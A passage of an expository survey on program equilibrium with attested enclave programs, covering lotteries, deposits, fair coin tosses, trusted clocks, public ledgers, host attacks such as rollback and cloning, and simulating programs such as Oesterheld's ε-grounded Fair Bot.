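The rule gives each host a veto. Nobody can hold a player below its cancellation payoff, because the player would abort first. In this game that payoff equals the minmax value of 0, so the veto doesn't weaken CliqueBot's punishment. But if cancellation gave each player a payoff of 1, every agreement that gave somebody less than 1 would fail, including agreements that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

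### Lotteries with a loser

Suppose the players agree to toss a fair coin. On heads only player 1 cooperates, and on tails only player 2 does. Each player gets 3 half the time and −1 the other half, or 1 on average, which is better than the 0 from cancelling. But once the coin has landed, the loser aborts to get 0 instead of −1. Since every toss has a loser, the contract always cancels the game, and both players get 0.

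Changing the order in which the players release their outputs doesn't fix this lottery. If player 1 has to release its output before it knows the result, player 2 can still abort whenever it has lost. Player 1 then gets −1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it would rather not play.

In general, a host aborts when, given what it knows, it expects less than its cancellation payoff. If either host may see the result while it can still abort, a lottery works only if every possible result gives each player at least its cancellation payoff. Of the four outcomes in the payoff table, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet this condition. The players can randomize between those two, which gives them equal payoffs between 0 and 2. The set of agreements possible under Tennenholtz's theorem is much larger.

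The test also limits what a leader can demand. With d = 0.6, the leader's program defects 60% of the time, leaving the follower with −1. A follower that sees the result first will abort in those cases, which raises its expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the leader's from 2.6 to 0.8. The leader can avoid this by having the contract collect the follower's output first. The leader itself has no reason to abort, because its possible payoffs, 2 and 3, are both above 0. If the token is divisible, the leader can instead transfer part of it every time, so that the follower always gets 0.2 and has no reason to abort. Divisible tokens restore the rest of Tennenholtz's agreements in the same way.

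### Deposits

Each host can put down a deposit D before the programs run and lose it if its output is missing at the deadline. The loser of the coin toss then gets −1 by accepting the result and −D by withholding its output. Under the rule that counts a missing output as defection, withholding yields 3 − D, compared with 2 for cooperating. In both cases, a deposit of 1 removes the gain from withholding but leaves the player indifferent, and a larger deposit gives it a reason to release the output.

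The deposit has to cover the difference between the cancellation payoff and the worst possible result, however unlikely it is. A lottery in which a player gains 2 with 99% probability and loses 100 with 1% probability has an average payoff of 0.98 but requires a deposit of 100. Sun and colleagues observed in 2023 that most commitment devices in use relied on monitoring and penalties, and that these fall short when payoffs have fat tails, meaning that extreme results are too likely to ignore. They mention incidents in which somebody exploited such an asymmetry and caused a loss of $20 million.

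A contract can't distinguish a host that withheld its output from one whose network failed. If one honest output in a hundred goes missing, a deposit of 1 costs an honest host 0.01 on average, in addition to the cooperation it loses. A player that has lost a toss can also try to block the winner's message. If the block succeeds, the contract cancels the game and takes the winner's deposit. Giving that deposit to the other player as compensation would increase the incentive to block.

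The contract also has to identify the host at fault. CliqueBot can't finish without the other side's quote, so player 2 could withhold its quote and make it look as if player 1 had aborted. The players can prevent this by posting their quotes and outputs on the blockchain, with a separate deadline for each. The blockchain then shows who missed a deadline first.

### The commitment folk theorem

Lotteries matter more in games where the players can't both have what they want. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives an example in which two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. A player who fights therefore always gets at least 2.

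Programs that randomise independently sometimes both fight or both relinquish. If they give both players the same average payoff, that payoff is at most 3⅛, reached when each program relinquishes with probability 3/8. Kalai and colleagues give this figure for a variant with two styles of fighting, and the arithmetic is the same here. If a coin toss decides which program relinquishes, each player gets 5 on average.

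Their theorem extends Tennenholtz's to joint lotteries of this kind in any finite two-player game. The players can reach in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs from such a lottery that gives each player at least their minmax value.

Each player in the proof submits a device with three parts: a description of a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices describe the same lottery, they add the two numbers, drop anything before the decimal point, and use the result to draw the pair of actions. With 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the draw is 0.3, which might mean that player 1 relinquishes. If one player picks its number at random, the draw is random whatever the other player picks. If the descriptions differ, both devices play their fallback actions. Each player chooses its fallback to hold the other to its minmax value, and a player that deviates can't gain.

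The players don't have to use these devices. Each action in the base game has a neutral device that plays it, and the opponent's device can't distinguish between neutral devices. Attestation offers a close equivalent, since a player can decline to send a quote and choose its action by hand. The other program can then determine that the player hasn't committed, but not which action the player will choose.

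In the theorem, however, this freedom ends when the players submit their devices, so nobody can withdraw after the draw. The host of an attested program still can. Both players will enter the lottery for an average payoff of 5, but the loser will cancel if that means both players fight and get 2.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a game in which this problem doesn't arise. Two players want the same indivisible item, and each can insist or yield. If exactly one insists, it gets the item and a payoff of 3, while the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who insists gives each player 2.5 on average, and the loser still prefers its 2 to a cancelled game.

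| Lottery decided by a fair coin | Average | Loser's payoff | Cancellation payoff | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which player cooperates | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Which player relinquishes | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Which player gets the item | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | None |

The commitment folk theorem therefore applies directly to attested programs only for lotteries like the last one. Other lotteries need a deposit or a way to hide the result until nobody can stop it from taking effect.

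Kalai and colleagues describe how players could hide their choices without sealed envelopes. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can work out which, but the owner can prove it later by revealing the factors. The outcome depends on whether both players chose the same number of factors. The player that reveals last already knows the outcome, so it can refuse to reveal its factors if it has lost.

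### Coin tosses that a player can quit

Perhaps the remaining player could finish the toss alone when the other one quits, so that quitting would gain nothing. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages can achieve this completely. Suppose two parties exchange messages for r rounds and then each output a bit, and that honest parties output the same bit with probability ½ + ε. Then one of them can quit in a way that shifts the other's bit away from 50–50 by at least

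ε / (4r + 1).

If honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the shift is at least 1/(8r + 2). With ten rounds, that minimum is 1/82, or about 1.2 percentage points.

The proof uses the bit that each party would output if the other quit at a given point in the protocol. These two default bits are independent before the first message and usually agree by the end, so their agreement must increase at some point in between. A cheater can follow the protocol up to that point, look at its own default bit, and, depending on the bit, either quit at once or send one more message and then quit. Cleve defines 4r + 1 such strategies and shows that their average effect reaches the bound, so at least one of them must reach it.

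The cheater never sends a false message, so requiring every message to come from an attested program doesn't prevent the cheating. Without breaking into the enclave, the host can collect the program's next message, withhold it, make the program respond as if the other side had quit, and read the bit that the program outputs. The host then decides whether to deliver the message. Pass and colleagues note that Cleve's bound still applies to attested processors if they have no trusted clock, meaning one that the host can't manipulate.

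The bound does not necessarily break the equilibrium, because it guarantees only that at least one player can shift the other's bit in some direction, which may be the direction that hurts the cheater. If the shift is profitable, the cheater gains at least 4/82, or about 0.05, in the Prisoner's Dilemma lottery with ten rounds, because the payoffs for winning and losing differ by 4. Cleve also describes a protocol in which the possible shift shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r, so the players can reduce the incentive to cheat by exchanging more messages.

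In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, Groce and Katz study what becomes possible when players quit only if it benefits them. They criticise an earlier impossibility result for such players because, in its setting, the players had no reason to compute the function even with fairness guaranteed. Likewise, a lottery must give both players a higher average payoff than cancellation, or they have no reason to run it.

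### Trusted clocks

*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two standards for joint computation. In a fair protocol, a cheater can abort, but only before learning anything new. In a fully secure protocol, a cheater can't stop the honest parties from getting their outputs. Program games assume full security, because every program returns an action.

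Fairness would be enough to make the lotteries work, provided that the loser also can't block the payment. The players could lock their tokens in a contract that accepts a signed result from either program. Once the winner's program has the result, the winner can submit it even if the loser withholds it. Before that, a host gets 0 for certain if it aborts and 1 on average if it continues, so it continues.

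Pass and colleagues worked out when attested processors can provide fairness.

| Trusted clocks | Computations in general | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player has one | Impossible | Impossible |
| One player has one | Impossible | Possible |
| Both players have one | Possible, with a delay | Possible, with a delay |

If both enclaves have clocks, each computes the result and is set to reveal it to its host after an extremely long wait. The enclaves send each other acknowledgements, and each enclave halves its remaining wait whenever it receives one. Suppose host 1 stops passing on messages when its enclave is due to reveal the result in round 512. Player 2's enclave is at most one halving behind, so it will reveal the result by round 1,024. In general, if a cheater learns the result by round r, the other player learns it by round 2r.

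This guarantee works poorly with a contract that has a deadline. If the contract cancels the game in round 1,000, host 1 learns the result in time to decide, but player 2 learns it too late to claim. A later deadline doesn't help, because host 1 can stop the exchange earlier. The contract would have to accept results indefinitely, and the tokens would stay locked for as long as the cheater chose. Choudhuri, Green and colleagues similarly criticize the protocol in *Fairness in an Unfair World* because the cheater can stretch the delay to minutes or hours.

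General fairness is impossible if only one enclave has a clock. The proof uses contract signing, in which two parties exchange signatures. A fair protocol must remain fair without its last message, since the party that should have sent it could have quit just before. Removing one message after another eventually leaves a protocol with no messages, in which the parties would have to obtain each other's signatures without communicating. When both enclaves have clocks, each removal can lengthen the wait, and the argument fails once the wait becomes exponentially long. But a party without a protected clock can run its part of the protocol faster, so its wait never grows and the argument holds.

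A coin toss is easier. Suppose player 1 has the enclave with the clock. The enclave tosses a coin and sends the result to player 2 over an encrypted connection in round 3, but doesn't show it to player 1 until round 4. If nothing arrives in round 3, player 2 tosses its own coin. Player 1 can block the message, but only without knowing the result. Without the clock, player 1 could tell the enclave that round 4 had already begun. The security proof also assumes a public string from a trusted setup.

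For the lotteries, one enclave with a clock may therefore be enough. If player 1 blocks the coin, the contract cancels the game, and player 1 gets 0 instead of an average of 1. If player 2 learns in round 3 that it has lost, it can't stop player 1 from receiving the signed result in round 4 and submitting it. This is an inference from the protocol, and it assumes that the contract already controls both tokens.

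### Public ledgers

Choudhuri and colleagues achieve fairness without trusted clocks by adding a public ledger. Anyone can post to it, nobody can erase anything, and whoever posts a message receives a proof of publication that nobody can forge. They suggest using a blockchain or Google's public log of website certificates. With two players, the protocol works like this:

1. The enclaves check each other's quotes and agree on a secret key.
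2. Each player picks a random secret. The players then run an ordinary joint computation, which produces the result encrypted under the enclaves' key, along with a check value for each secret. If one host quits at this stage, the other keeps its secret, and nobody can read the result.
3. The players exchange their secrets. Either host may quit after receiving the other's.
4. A host that has both secrets posts them on the ledger and receives the proof of publication.
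5. Its enclave decrypts the result only after checking both secrets and the proof.

A host that withheld its own secret in step 3 can read the result only by publishing both secrets on the ledger. The other player then copies them and its enclave decrypts the result too, so either both players can learn the result or neither can.

According to Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting*, two players need only one enclave between them if they share a ledger. In their own construction, player 1's enclave computes the result and encrypts a copy for player 2. The enclave reveals the result to player 1 only after player 1 gives it proof that the copy is on the ledger, where player 2 can read it. Pass and colleagues had proved that one enclave and a clock, without a ledger, are not enough.

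The guarantee depends on both the ledger and the enclaves. On a blockchain such as Bitcoin, where computing power protects the record, an attacker with enough time could forge a proof of publication, so Choudhuri and colleagues have the hardware impose a time limit. A host that can read its enclave's memory, as in the attacks of 2025 and 2026, could take the key and decrypt the result without posting anything to the ledger. In their design, the players would then lose only fairness, and the result would still be correct and the inputs private.

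A ledger also makes it possible to cancel an exchange of things that can't be returned. Suppose cooperating means handing over a confidential file, which lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. A contract can return a token, but it can't undo the transfer of a file that the recipient has already read. The enclaves can instead exchange the files in encrypted form and decrypt them only when given proof of publication on the ledger. A host that aborts early then gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get from a completed exchange, and a host that has read the file it received can no longer stop the other host from reading the file it was sent.

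Unlike a deposit, this protection doesn't depend on knowing how much a player would gain by aborting. Choudhuri and colleagues give the example of a bidder who is the first to learn that she has lost an auction, claims that the network failed, and bids again just above the winning price. The penalty needed to deter her depends on what learning the result early is worth to her, and they argue that in many cases nobody can put a value on such knowledge.

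For lotteries, the contract that holds the tokens can use the same ledger. The time limit for claiming them should start only when somebody publishes the secrets. Otherwise, a player could publish them at the last moment and leave the other no time to claim. The loser then can't find out that it has lost without letting the winner collect. In the game of fighting and relinquishing, a host that aborts before publication gets 2, while one that continues expects 5. Players can then get the payoffs of the commitment folk theorem without deposits, as long as the contract can carry out the actions itself.

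## Hosts that choose inputs, restart programs and run copies

A host that delivers its program's signed output on time can still influence what that output is. The host supplies everything the program reads and decides how often it runs, whereas in the theory a program reads only the other program and runs once. (The payoff calculations here are arithmetic, and the applications to program games are inferences from how the hardware works, not published results.)

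### A genuine quote from the wrong enclave

Suppose both players lock their tokens under CliqueBot, and each token returns to its owner if the owner's program defects. Player 1 launches a second enclave with a different program, obtains a genuine quote from it and shows the quote to its own CliqueBot. That CliqueBot finds a mismatch, so it defects and returns player 1's token. Player 2's CliqueBot has received the right quote, so it transfers player 2's token. Player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets −1, although nobody forged a quote or withheld an output. A challenge doesn't prevent this, because the second enclave can answer it too.

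A contract that moves both tokens or neither removes the gain, because player 1 gets 0. If the agreement includes outcomes in which only one player cooperates, each program can put a hash of the quote it read into its signed output, and the contract can reject any output based on a quote the other player never posted.

Other inputs need other safeguards.

| Input | What the program can check | What the host can still do |
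|---|---|---|
| The other program's quote | The manufacturer's signature and the program's own challenge | Show a genuine quote from the wrong enclave |
| The other program's text | Its hash, against the measurement in the quote | Withhold it |
| A market price | The publisher's signature and the time stamp | Choose among several signed prices |
| The time | Nothing, without a protected clock or a ledger | Report any time |
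| The program's own saved data | That the same program encrypted it on the same machine | Supply an older version |
| Answers from the operating system | At most, whether an answer is plausible | Choose the answers |

A signature on a market price doesn't stop the host from choosing which signed price to give the program. If a publisher signs one price a minute and the program accepts any price from the last ten minutes, the host can choose among ten prices. The measured code should therefore specify the minute whose price it will accept.

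### Time

*Giving State to the Stateless* (Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, 2019) suggests that a program could count new blocks on a blockchain as a rough clock. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and an enclave can check the computing work behind each one. The host can't easily produce blocks ahead of time, but it can hide the newest ones, so this clock can run slow but not fast.

That is good enough for a program that returns a token after a deadline, because its host gains only if the deadline seems to come early. It doesn't work for a program that has to reject late claims, because the host can make a late claim look on time. The contract that holds the tokens should enforce deadlines for claims itself.

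A protected clock inside the processor doesn't fully solve this problem either, because the host can pause the program just after it reads the time and resume it an hour later. The program can therefore show that it acted after the time it read, but not that it acted before a given deadline.

### Answers from a hostile operating system

Ordinary programs ask the operating system for memory, files and the time. In *Iago Attacks* (2013), Checkoway and Shacham studied a hostile operating system that can't read or change a program's memory and can only choose the numbers it returns to the program. In their experiments, such a system could make a four-line program carry out arbitrary computation, though the program was written only to request 100 bytes of memory.

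Another of their attacks targets randomness. The Apache web server starts several processes with the same pool of random data, and each process mixes in its own identification number and the current time. If the operating system gives two processes the same number and time, they generate the same random values. An attacker can then replay a recorded connection and turn one payment into several, even if the first process has a good source of random numbers.

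Checkoway and Shacham ran their attacks on ordinary Linux and don't claim to have broken any particular protection system. They conclude that such systems are better suited to small, specialised programs with few connections to the operating system. CliqueBot can be such a program, since it only compares measurements and signs a result. An AI agent that reads files and calls tools is much more exposed to these attacks. Putting the agent in a protected virtual machine helps, because the measured software then includes the operating system. However, the host still supplies the disk and the network.

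### Old data and extra copies

A program loses its memory when the host stops its enclave or the power fails, so it has to save its data on the host's disk. SGX encrypts the data with a key that depends on the machine and the measurement, so the host can't read or alter the file. But the host can keep an old version and supply it later, which is called a rollback. Kaptchuk and colleagues mention the phone at the centre of the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI, whose four-character passcode was defeated in a laboratory attack by restoring the phone to an earlier state.

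The host can also run several copies at once. Briongos, Karame and colleagues explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) that SGX prevents a host from copying an enclave's live memory but lets it launch the same program as many times as the machine's resources allow. All copies on a machine have the same measurement and can decrypt the same saved data, and Intel acknowledges that no mechanism distinguishes them. A valid quote therefore shows that at least one copy is running but doesn't rule out others.

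Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found that 14 were vulnerable to attacks in which the host runs multiple copies of a program. Nine of the 14 were databases, where a host can send different customers to different copies so that one customer never sees another's changes.

In the token game, player 1 can exploit copies if the program saves its private key. Player 1 shows one copy the right quote and another a wrong one, and collects both a signed transfer and a signed refund for the same token. Player 1 can then wait to see whether player 2's transfer reaches the blockchain before choosing which to publish. The contract that moves both tokens or neither prevents this too.

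A contract cannot undo the damage when copies of a program leak a secret. Suppose country 2 gives its lowest acceptable offer to a program on country 1's machine, and each copy of the program answers only one question, whether country 2 would accept a given offer. If country 1 can run ten copies, it can ask each in turn about the midpoint of the remaining range and narrow the secret to 1/1,024 of the original range.

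Briongos and colleagues built CloneBuster to detect copies of an enclave in the cloud. Each copy fills the same part of the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and measures how long it takes to read its data back. Copies push out each other's data, which slows the reading. In tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed copies and false alarms. But it only detects copies running at the same time on the same machine, so it would miss a host that runs its program five times in a row.

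### Rerunning a program until the draw is right

Suppose an attested program tosses a fair coin, and the host wants heads. The host runs the program, looks at the result, and restarts it if the result is tails. The chance that five runs all give tails is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, so the host gets heads within five runs with probability 31/32. A result with probability p appears within n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the prototype that Kaptchuk and colleagues built, launching an enclave took about 1.15 seconds, so five launches take less than six seconds.

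Each run uses genuine random numbers, and the output the host delivers has a valid signature. The other player can't tell there were four other runs. In the token game, the host can do this if the program saves its key or makes its draw before the token is locked.

Suppose both players agree on programs that cooperate with probability 1/2, giving each player an expected payoff of 1. Player 1 wants its own program to defect, so it reruns the program when the program cooperates.

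| Maximum number of runs | Chance that player 1 still cooperates | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Each player's payoff if both rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1.47 | −0.41 | 0.06 |

Player 2's program behaves the same no matter how many times player 1 reruns its own program, so x is 0. Both hosts therefore have a reason to keep rerunning their programs until those programs defect.

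### Which equilibria need honest randomness

CliqueBot doesn't use random numbers, so the same inputs give the same output however often its host runs it. The same is true of MAGE pairs that compare measurements. Rerunning the programs therefore doesn't prevent full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that the host can't change the inputs.

Agreements in which a program randomises its action fail if nothing prevents the host from rerunning the program. Suppose the leader's program defects with probability 0.6. With two runs to choose from, the leader can raise that probability to 0.84, which lowers the follower's expected payoff from 0.2 to −0.52. A follower who foresees this will refuse the agreement. A divisible token avoids the problem because the program no longer needs to randomise.

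Restarting a program can also weaken randomised punishments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment is to defect, but in some games a punishment works only if the other player can't predict it. Suppose player 1 punishes by choosing left or right, and player 2 gets 4 if it chooses the same side and 0 otherwise. A fair random choice limits player 2 to an expected payoff of 2, which deters it from breaking an agreement that gives it 3. But if player 1 prefers left and runs its program up to five times, stopping when it chooses left, player 2 can break the agreement, choose left and expect 4 × 31/32, or about 3.9.

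The agreement can still technically be an equilibrium. If nobody breaks it, no one is punished, so player 1 loses nothing by planning not to rerun. But player 2 has little reason to believe player 1 would follow that plan, because player 1 would want to abandon it as soon as punishment began. Tennenholtz's folk theorem doesn't have this problem, because in his model the program draws once and nobody can interfere.

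The joint lotteries of Kalai and colleagues, in which the sum of both players' numbers determines the result, are harder to manipulate by rerunning a program. A player benefits from rerunning only if it can change its number after seeing the other player's.

### What a single-use challenge can do

A challenge proves that a run is recent, but it doesn't limit the number of runs. Player 1 can run five enclaves on the same challenge and send only the answer it likes.

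The challenge is more useful if the program calculates its random draw from it. Suppose player 1's program already has a secret key, and player 1 has locked its token in the account controlled by that key. Player 2 then posts one random challenge on the blockchain. The program hashes the key together with the challenge and uses the result as its draw. Every restart and every copy with that key gets the same draw, and a new enclave with a different key doesn't control the token.

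This assumes that neither host can read the secret key, that player 2 posts only one challenge, and that the draw depends on nothing else that player 1 can vary. Kaptchuk and colleagues point out that calculating random numbers from the input doesn't generally protect programs with several steps, because a host that sees the result of one step can go back and try the next step with different inputs.

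### Hardware counters

A monotonic counter is a number in protected storage that can only increase. Each time a program saves its data, it increases the counter and records the new value in the file. If the host later supplies an older file, its value won't match the counter and the program refuses to continue. For a random draw, the program must increase the counter before the host can learn the result, so that the host can't get another draw by stopping and restarting the program.

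Counters don't stop a host from running copies of a program, as Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2023) note in *No Forking Way*. Two copies can both load the latest file, find the right counter value and then receive different inputs. Three of the 14 vulnerable applications in the 2026 analysis used counters. One application, Proof of Luck, prevents copies by reserving every counter on the machine when it starts, which leaves none for other programs.

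The defence also assumes that the storage exists and that the host can't tamper with it. In 2019 Kaptchuk and colleagues wrote that an SGX processor had about 200 counters, shared by all enclaves, and that attackers had bypassed such storage on other devices with relatively cheap equipment. Briongos and colleagues report that SGX has no hardware counters in the cloud. Counters also don't work across machines.

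*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, by Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, instead proposes a protocol that detects old data and diverging copies. In a one-shot game, detection may come too late unless the tokens stay locked until the check is complete.

### A ledger that fixes inputs and random numbers

Simply saving a program's encrypted data on a public ledger doesn't prevent a rollback, because the host can show the enclave an old copy of the ledger. Kaptchuk and colleagues therefore record each input before the program uses it. They call their protocol Enclave-Ledger Interaction, and in simplified form each step works like this:

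1. The host chooses the program's next input, combines it with a random number, and posts a hash of the two on the ledger.
2. The ledger returns a proof of publication.
3. The host gives the enclave the proof, the input, the random number and the program's encrypted data, which includes the number of the current step.
4. The enclave checks that the proof is genuine, that the ledger contains the right number of entries for this step, and that the newest entry matches the input.
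5. The enclave calculates the program's random numbers from its secret key and the ledger entry. It then runs the step and encrypts the new data for the host to store.

The host can still repeat an old step, but only with the same input and the same random numbers, so it gets the same output. The coin that gave heads with probability 31/32 is fair again, because all five runs give the same result. Copies that share the key are harmless for the same reason. In the full version, the ledger entries form a chain, and each step's random numbers depend on the whole history.

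A program can also read inputs from the ledger. If both players post their quotes there, CliqueBot can accept only the quote that player 2 posted, so player 1 can't substitute a quote from another enclave.

The main version of the protocol lets the host start the same program again as a new session with new random numbers, which would bring the rerun problem back in a program game. Kaptchuk and colleagues describe how to get a one-time program instead, by calculating the session's identifier from the secret key and the program itself. For a program game, the secret key must also be the one that controls the token.

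The protocol doesn't need persistent storage or a random number generator in the enclave, but the secret key must stay secret. It also relies on the ledger's proofs of publication, which can be forged on Bitcoin at a high cost. Kaptchuk and colleagues estimated that forging seven blocks would cost at least 87.5 bitcoins, given the mining rewards of the time. A host that forges an entry gets another draw, so the stakes should be well below that cost, especially since one forgery may serve many games at once. An honest step on Bitcoin takes about 70 minutes, including confirmations.

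A host that dislikes the draw can't replace it, but it can still abort.

### A model for weaker hardware

The model of Pass and colleagues leaves out most of these problems by assuming that an enclave always continues from its latest state and has true random numbers and a unique identifier. In *AGATE* (2025), Martinico and Kohlweiss question whether any real processor can provide all of this, and they replace the single ideal processor with a family of models. Each model specifies the features that programs can use, the attacks that the host can carry out, and what the attestation signature covers.

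One possible feature is a protected clock. In the model, this clock counts rounds instead of seconds and advances only when every registered participant has agreed. To represent rollback, the model keeps a separate copy of the enclave's state after each run, and the host can choose which copy to continue from. If the host continues from several, the program forks into branches with different histories. A rollback is a fork in which the host abandons one branch.

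Martinico and Kohlweiss argue that the signature should cover the supporting software and hardware functions as well as the program and its output, since a program that relies on a protected clock isn't safe on a machine without one. A player could use this information to decide whether to cooperate. CliqueBot can tolerate forks if it has a contract that moves both tokens or neither. Forks remain a problem for a program that draws its action at random, unless something else fixes the draw.

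They also outline how to wrap a program in protective code so that a weaker machine behaves like a stronger one. Their general claims are conjectures, but they work through the case of rollback. The wrapper stores a hash of the program's latest state in trusted storage, checks the current state against it before each run, and stops the program if they don't match. A host that tries to resume the program from an old state therefore only causes an abort, which the players can deal with by cancelling the game or requiring a deposit.

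## Programs that simulate each other, and execution that varies between runs

CliqueBot and the MAGE pairs cooperate only with programs that their owners have agreed on down to the last byte. A program that judges its opponent by behaviour doesn't need such an agreement. The simplest way to find out how another program will act is to run it, and an enclave that holds the other program's text can do that. (The payoff calculations below are arithmetic, and the applications to enclaves are inferences, unless they come with a source.)

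### Oesterheld's simulating program

The obvious design is a program that simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. If both players submit this program, the programs simulate each other without end. Oesterheld solved this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent, and otherwise simulate and copy as before. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, calls this program the ε-grounded Fair Bot.

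Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates at once with probability e, and otherwise simulates the other player's program and copies its move. Program 1 may then simulate program 2, which may simulate program 1, and so on. The chance that this chain is still going after n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At e = 0.1, it is below 1% after 44 runs. The average chain has 1/e runs, counting the real one, which is 10 runs at e = 0.1 and 100 at e = 0.01. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players always cooperate and receive 2.

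If player 1 instead submits a program that cooperates with probability p, player 2's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. Player 1 then expects

3(e + (1 − e)p) − p = 3e + (2 − 3e)p.

When e is below two thirds, player 1's expected payoff increases with p, so player 1 can't do better than always cooperating. An unconditional defector gets 3e, which is 0.3 when e = 0.1. The fall in player 2's cooperation, x, is 1 − e, so the limit on e is the usual requirement that x be at least one third.

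Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Other repeated-game strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move can also be turned into programs this way, and the programs have the same weaknesses as the strategies. For example, tit for tat loses one round to a permanent defector, and the simulating program loses e on average against one.

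The random element is unnecessary if one player commits first. In *49*, a podcast episode about program equilibrium, Oesterheld told Filan (2026) that the leader could submit a program that runs the follower's program and copies its action. With the payoffs used here, the follower then gets 2 by submitting a program that always cooperates and 0 by submitting one that defects.

### Differences in code that no longer matter

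The simulating program responds only to the other program's action, so an extra space or a reworded condition in the other program's code has no effect. Either difference would make CliqueBot defect. Two versions of the simulating program can also use different values of e, since every chain of simulations still ends in cooperation.

Attested programs that simulate each other are easier to prepare than a MAGE pair because they need no information about each other in advance. At run time, the host supplies both programs' texts, and each program checks them against the measurements.

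Enclaves could also let player 2 simulate player 1's program without seeing its text, which the theory doesn't include. Player 1 would first check player 2's measured code to make sure it can't leak the text, then send the text in encrypted form to player 2's enclave, which would run the simulation.

An opponent that loops forever would keep its simulator running forever, so the simulating program should stop after a set number of nested runs and defect. The limit has to be high enough that it rarely interrupts chains of simulations that would have ended on their own. If each run has a probability e = 0.1 of ending the chain, a limit of 100 runs interrupts about three such chains in 100,000. At e = 0.01, the same limit interrupts 37% of them.

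Filan raised two objections to the program. The first is that the long chain of simulations seems wasteful. Oesterheld replied that a compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the chain's length at random and skip the simulations. The second objection is that the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a mistake. A player might choose at random from a list of programs in which the first cooperates unconditionally and each later one cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. An opponent that meets the unconditional cooperator can't tell whether it is playing the real game or being simulated by a later program on the list. If it defects, it could therefore lose that later program's cooperation.

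### More opponents and longer memories

Oesterheld's program can't reliably simulate two opponents at once. If each run starts two more with probability 1 − e, and e is below one half, new runs start faster than old ones end. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the process then ends with probability at most e/(1 − e), which is about one in nine at e = 0.1. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent works in some games, but not when the program has to identify which opponent to punish, because opponent 2 may be defecting only in response to opponent 3's defection.

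Their generalised program decides how deep to go before it simulates anything:

1. It receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below e. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it acts without looking at the other programs.
3. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, several times. Each time it gives them the same list with between one and T numbers removed from the front.
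4. It treats the simulated actions as the history of a repeated game and chooses its own action in response.

Suppose e is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Then T is 3. The simulated programs receive lists that begin with 0.35, 0.81 or 0.04, so their values of T are 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Every simulation has a smaller T than the run that started it, so the process must end.

Many of these simulations are duplicates. Cooper and colleagues show that if the programs don't store results, their expected running time is infinite when e is below one half, even though they halt with probability 1. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/e.

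If all programs receive the same list, this construction yields a folk theorem. Equilibria exist for all average payoffs that the players could reach with a joint lottery, as long as each player gets strictly more than its minmax value. This result and the commitment folk theorem both cover joint lotteries, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not. The other two theorems also include payoffs exactly equal to the minmax value, which this result excludes.

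### What simulation can't do with independent random numbers

For games with additively separable payoffs, including the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation works even if each program has its own private list. It still reaches every agreement that gives each player more than its minmax value and needs only independent randomisation. They also give a counterexample showing that this result does not extend to all games.

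Suppose three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer has no effect on a defector. Full cooperation can be a program equilibrium under Tennenholtz's theorem, because any two pirates can hold the third to 9.

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4 and bases this choice on a number so far down the list that the other programs never remove it. All of pirate 2's simulations therefore show the same action, which is defection only 3/4 of the time. The same is true of pirate 3's simulations, but they use a different list, so both pirates notice the defection and hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 therefore expects 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting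 instead, pirate 1 still expects about 10.66.

With a shared list, the other two programs see the same simulated actions and hire their lawyers together. They also see the defection whenever it really happens, except when T is 0.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no program can avoid this problem if it gets information about the others only by running them, provided that programs can't punish each other by running forever. A program can defect only when its simulations go at least t levels deep, and the others detect this only if their simulations go at least one level deeper. In the pirate game, if pirate 1 reaches depth t with probability at least 3/4, pirate 2 has to reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4 to deter it. Pirate 1 then has to reach depth t + 2 with at least that probability to deter pirate 2, and so on without limit, which is impossible for programs that halt.

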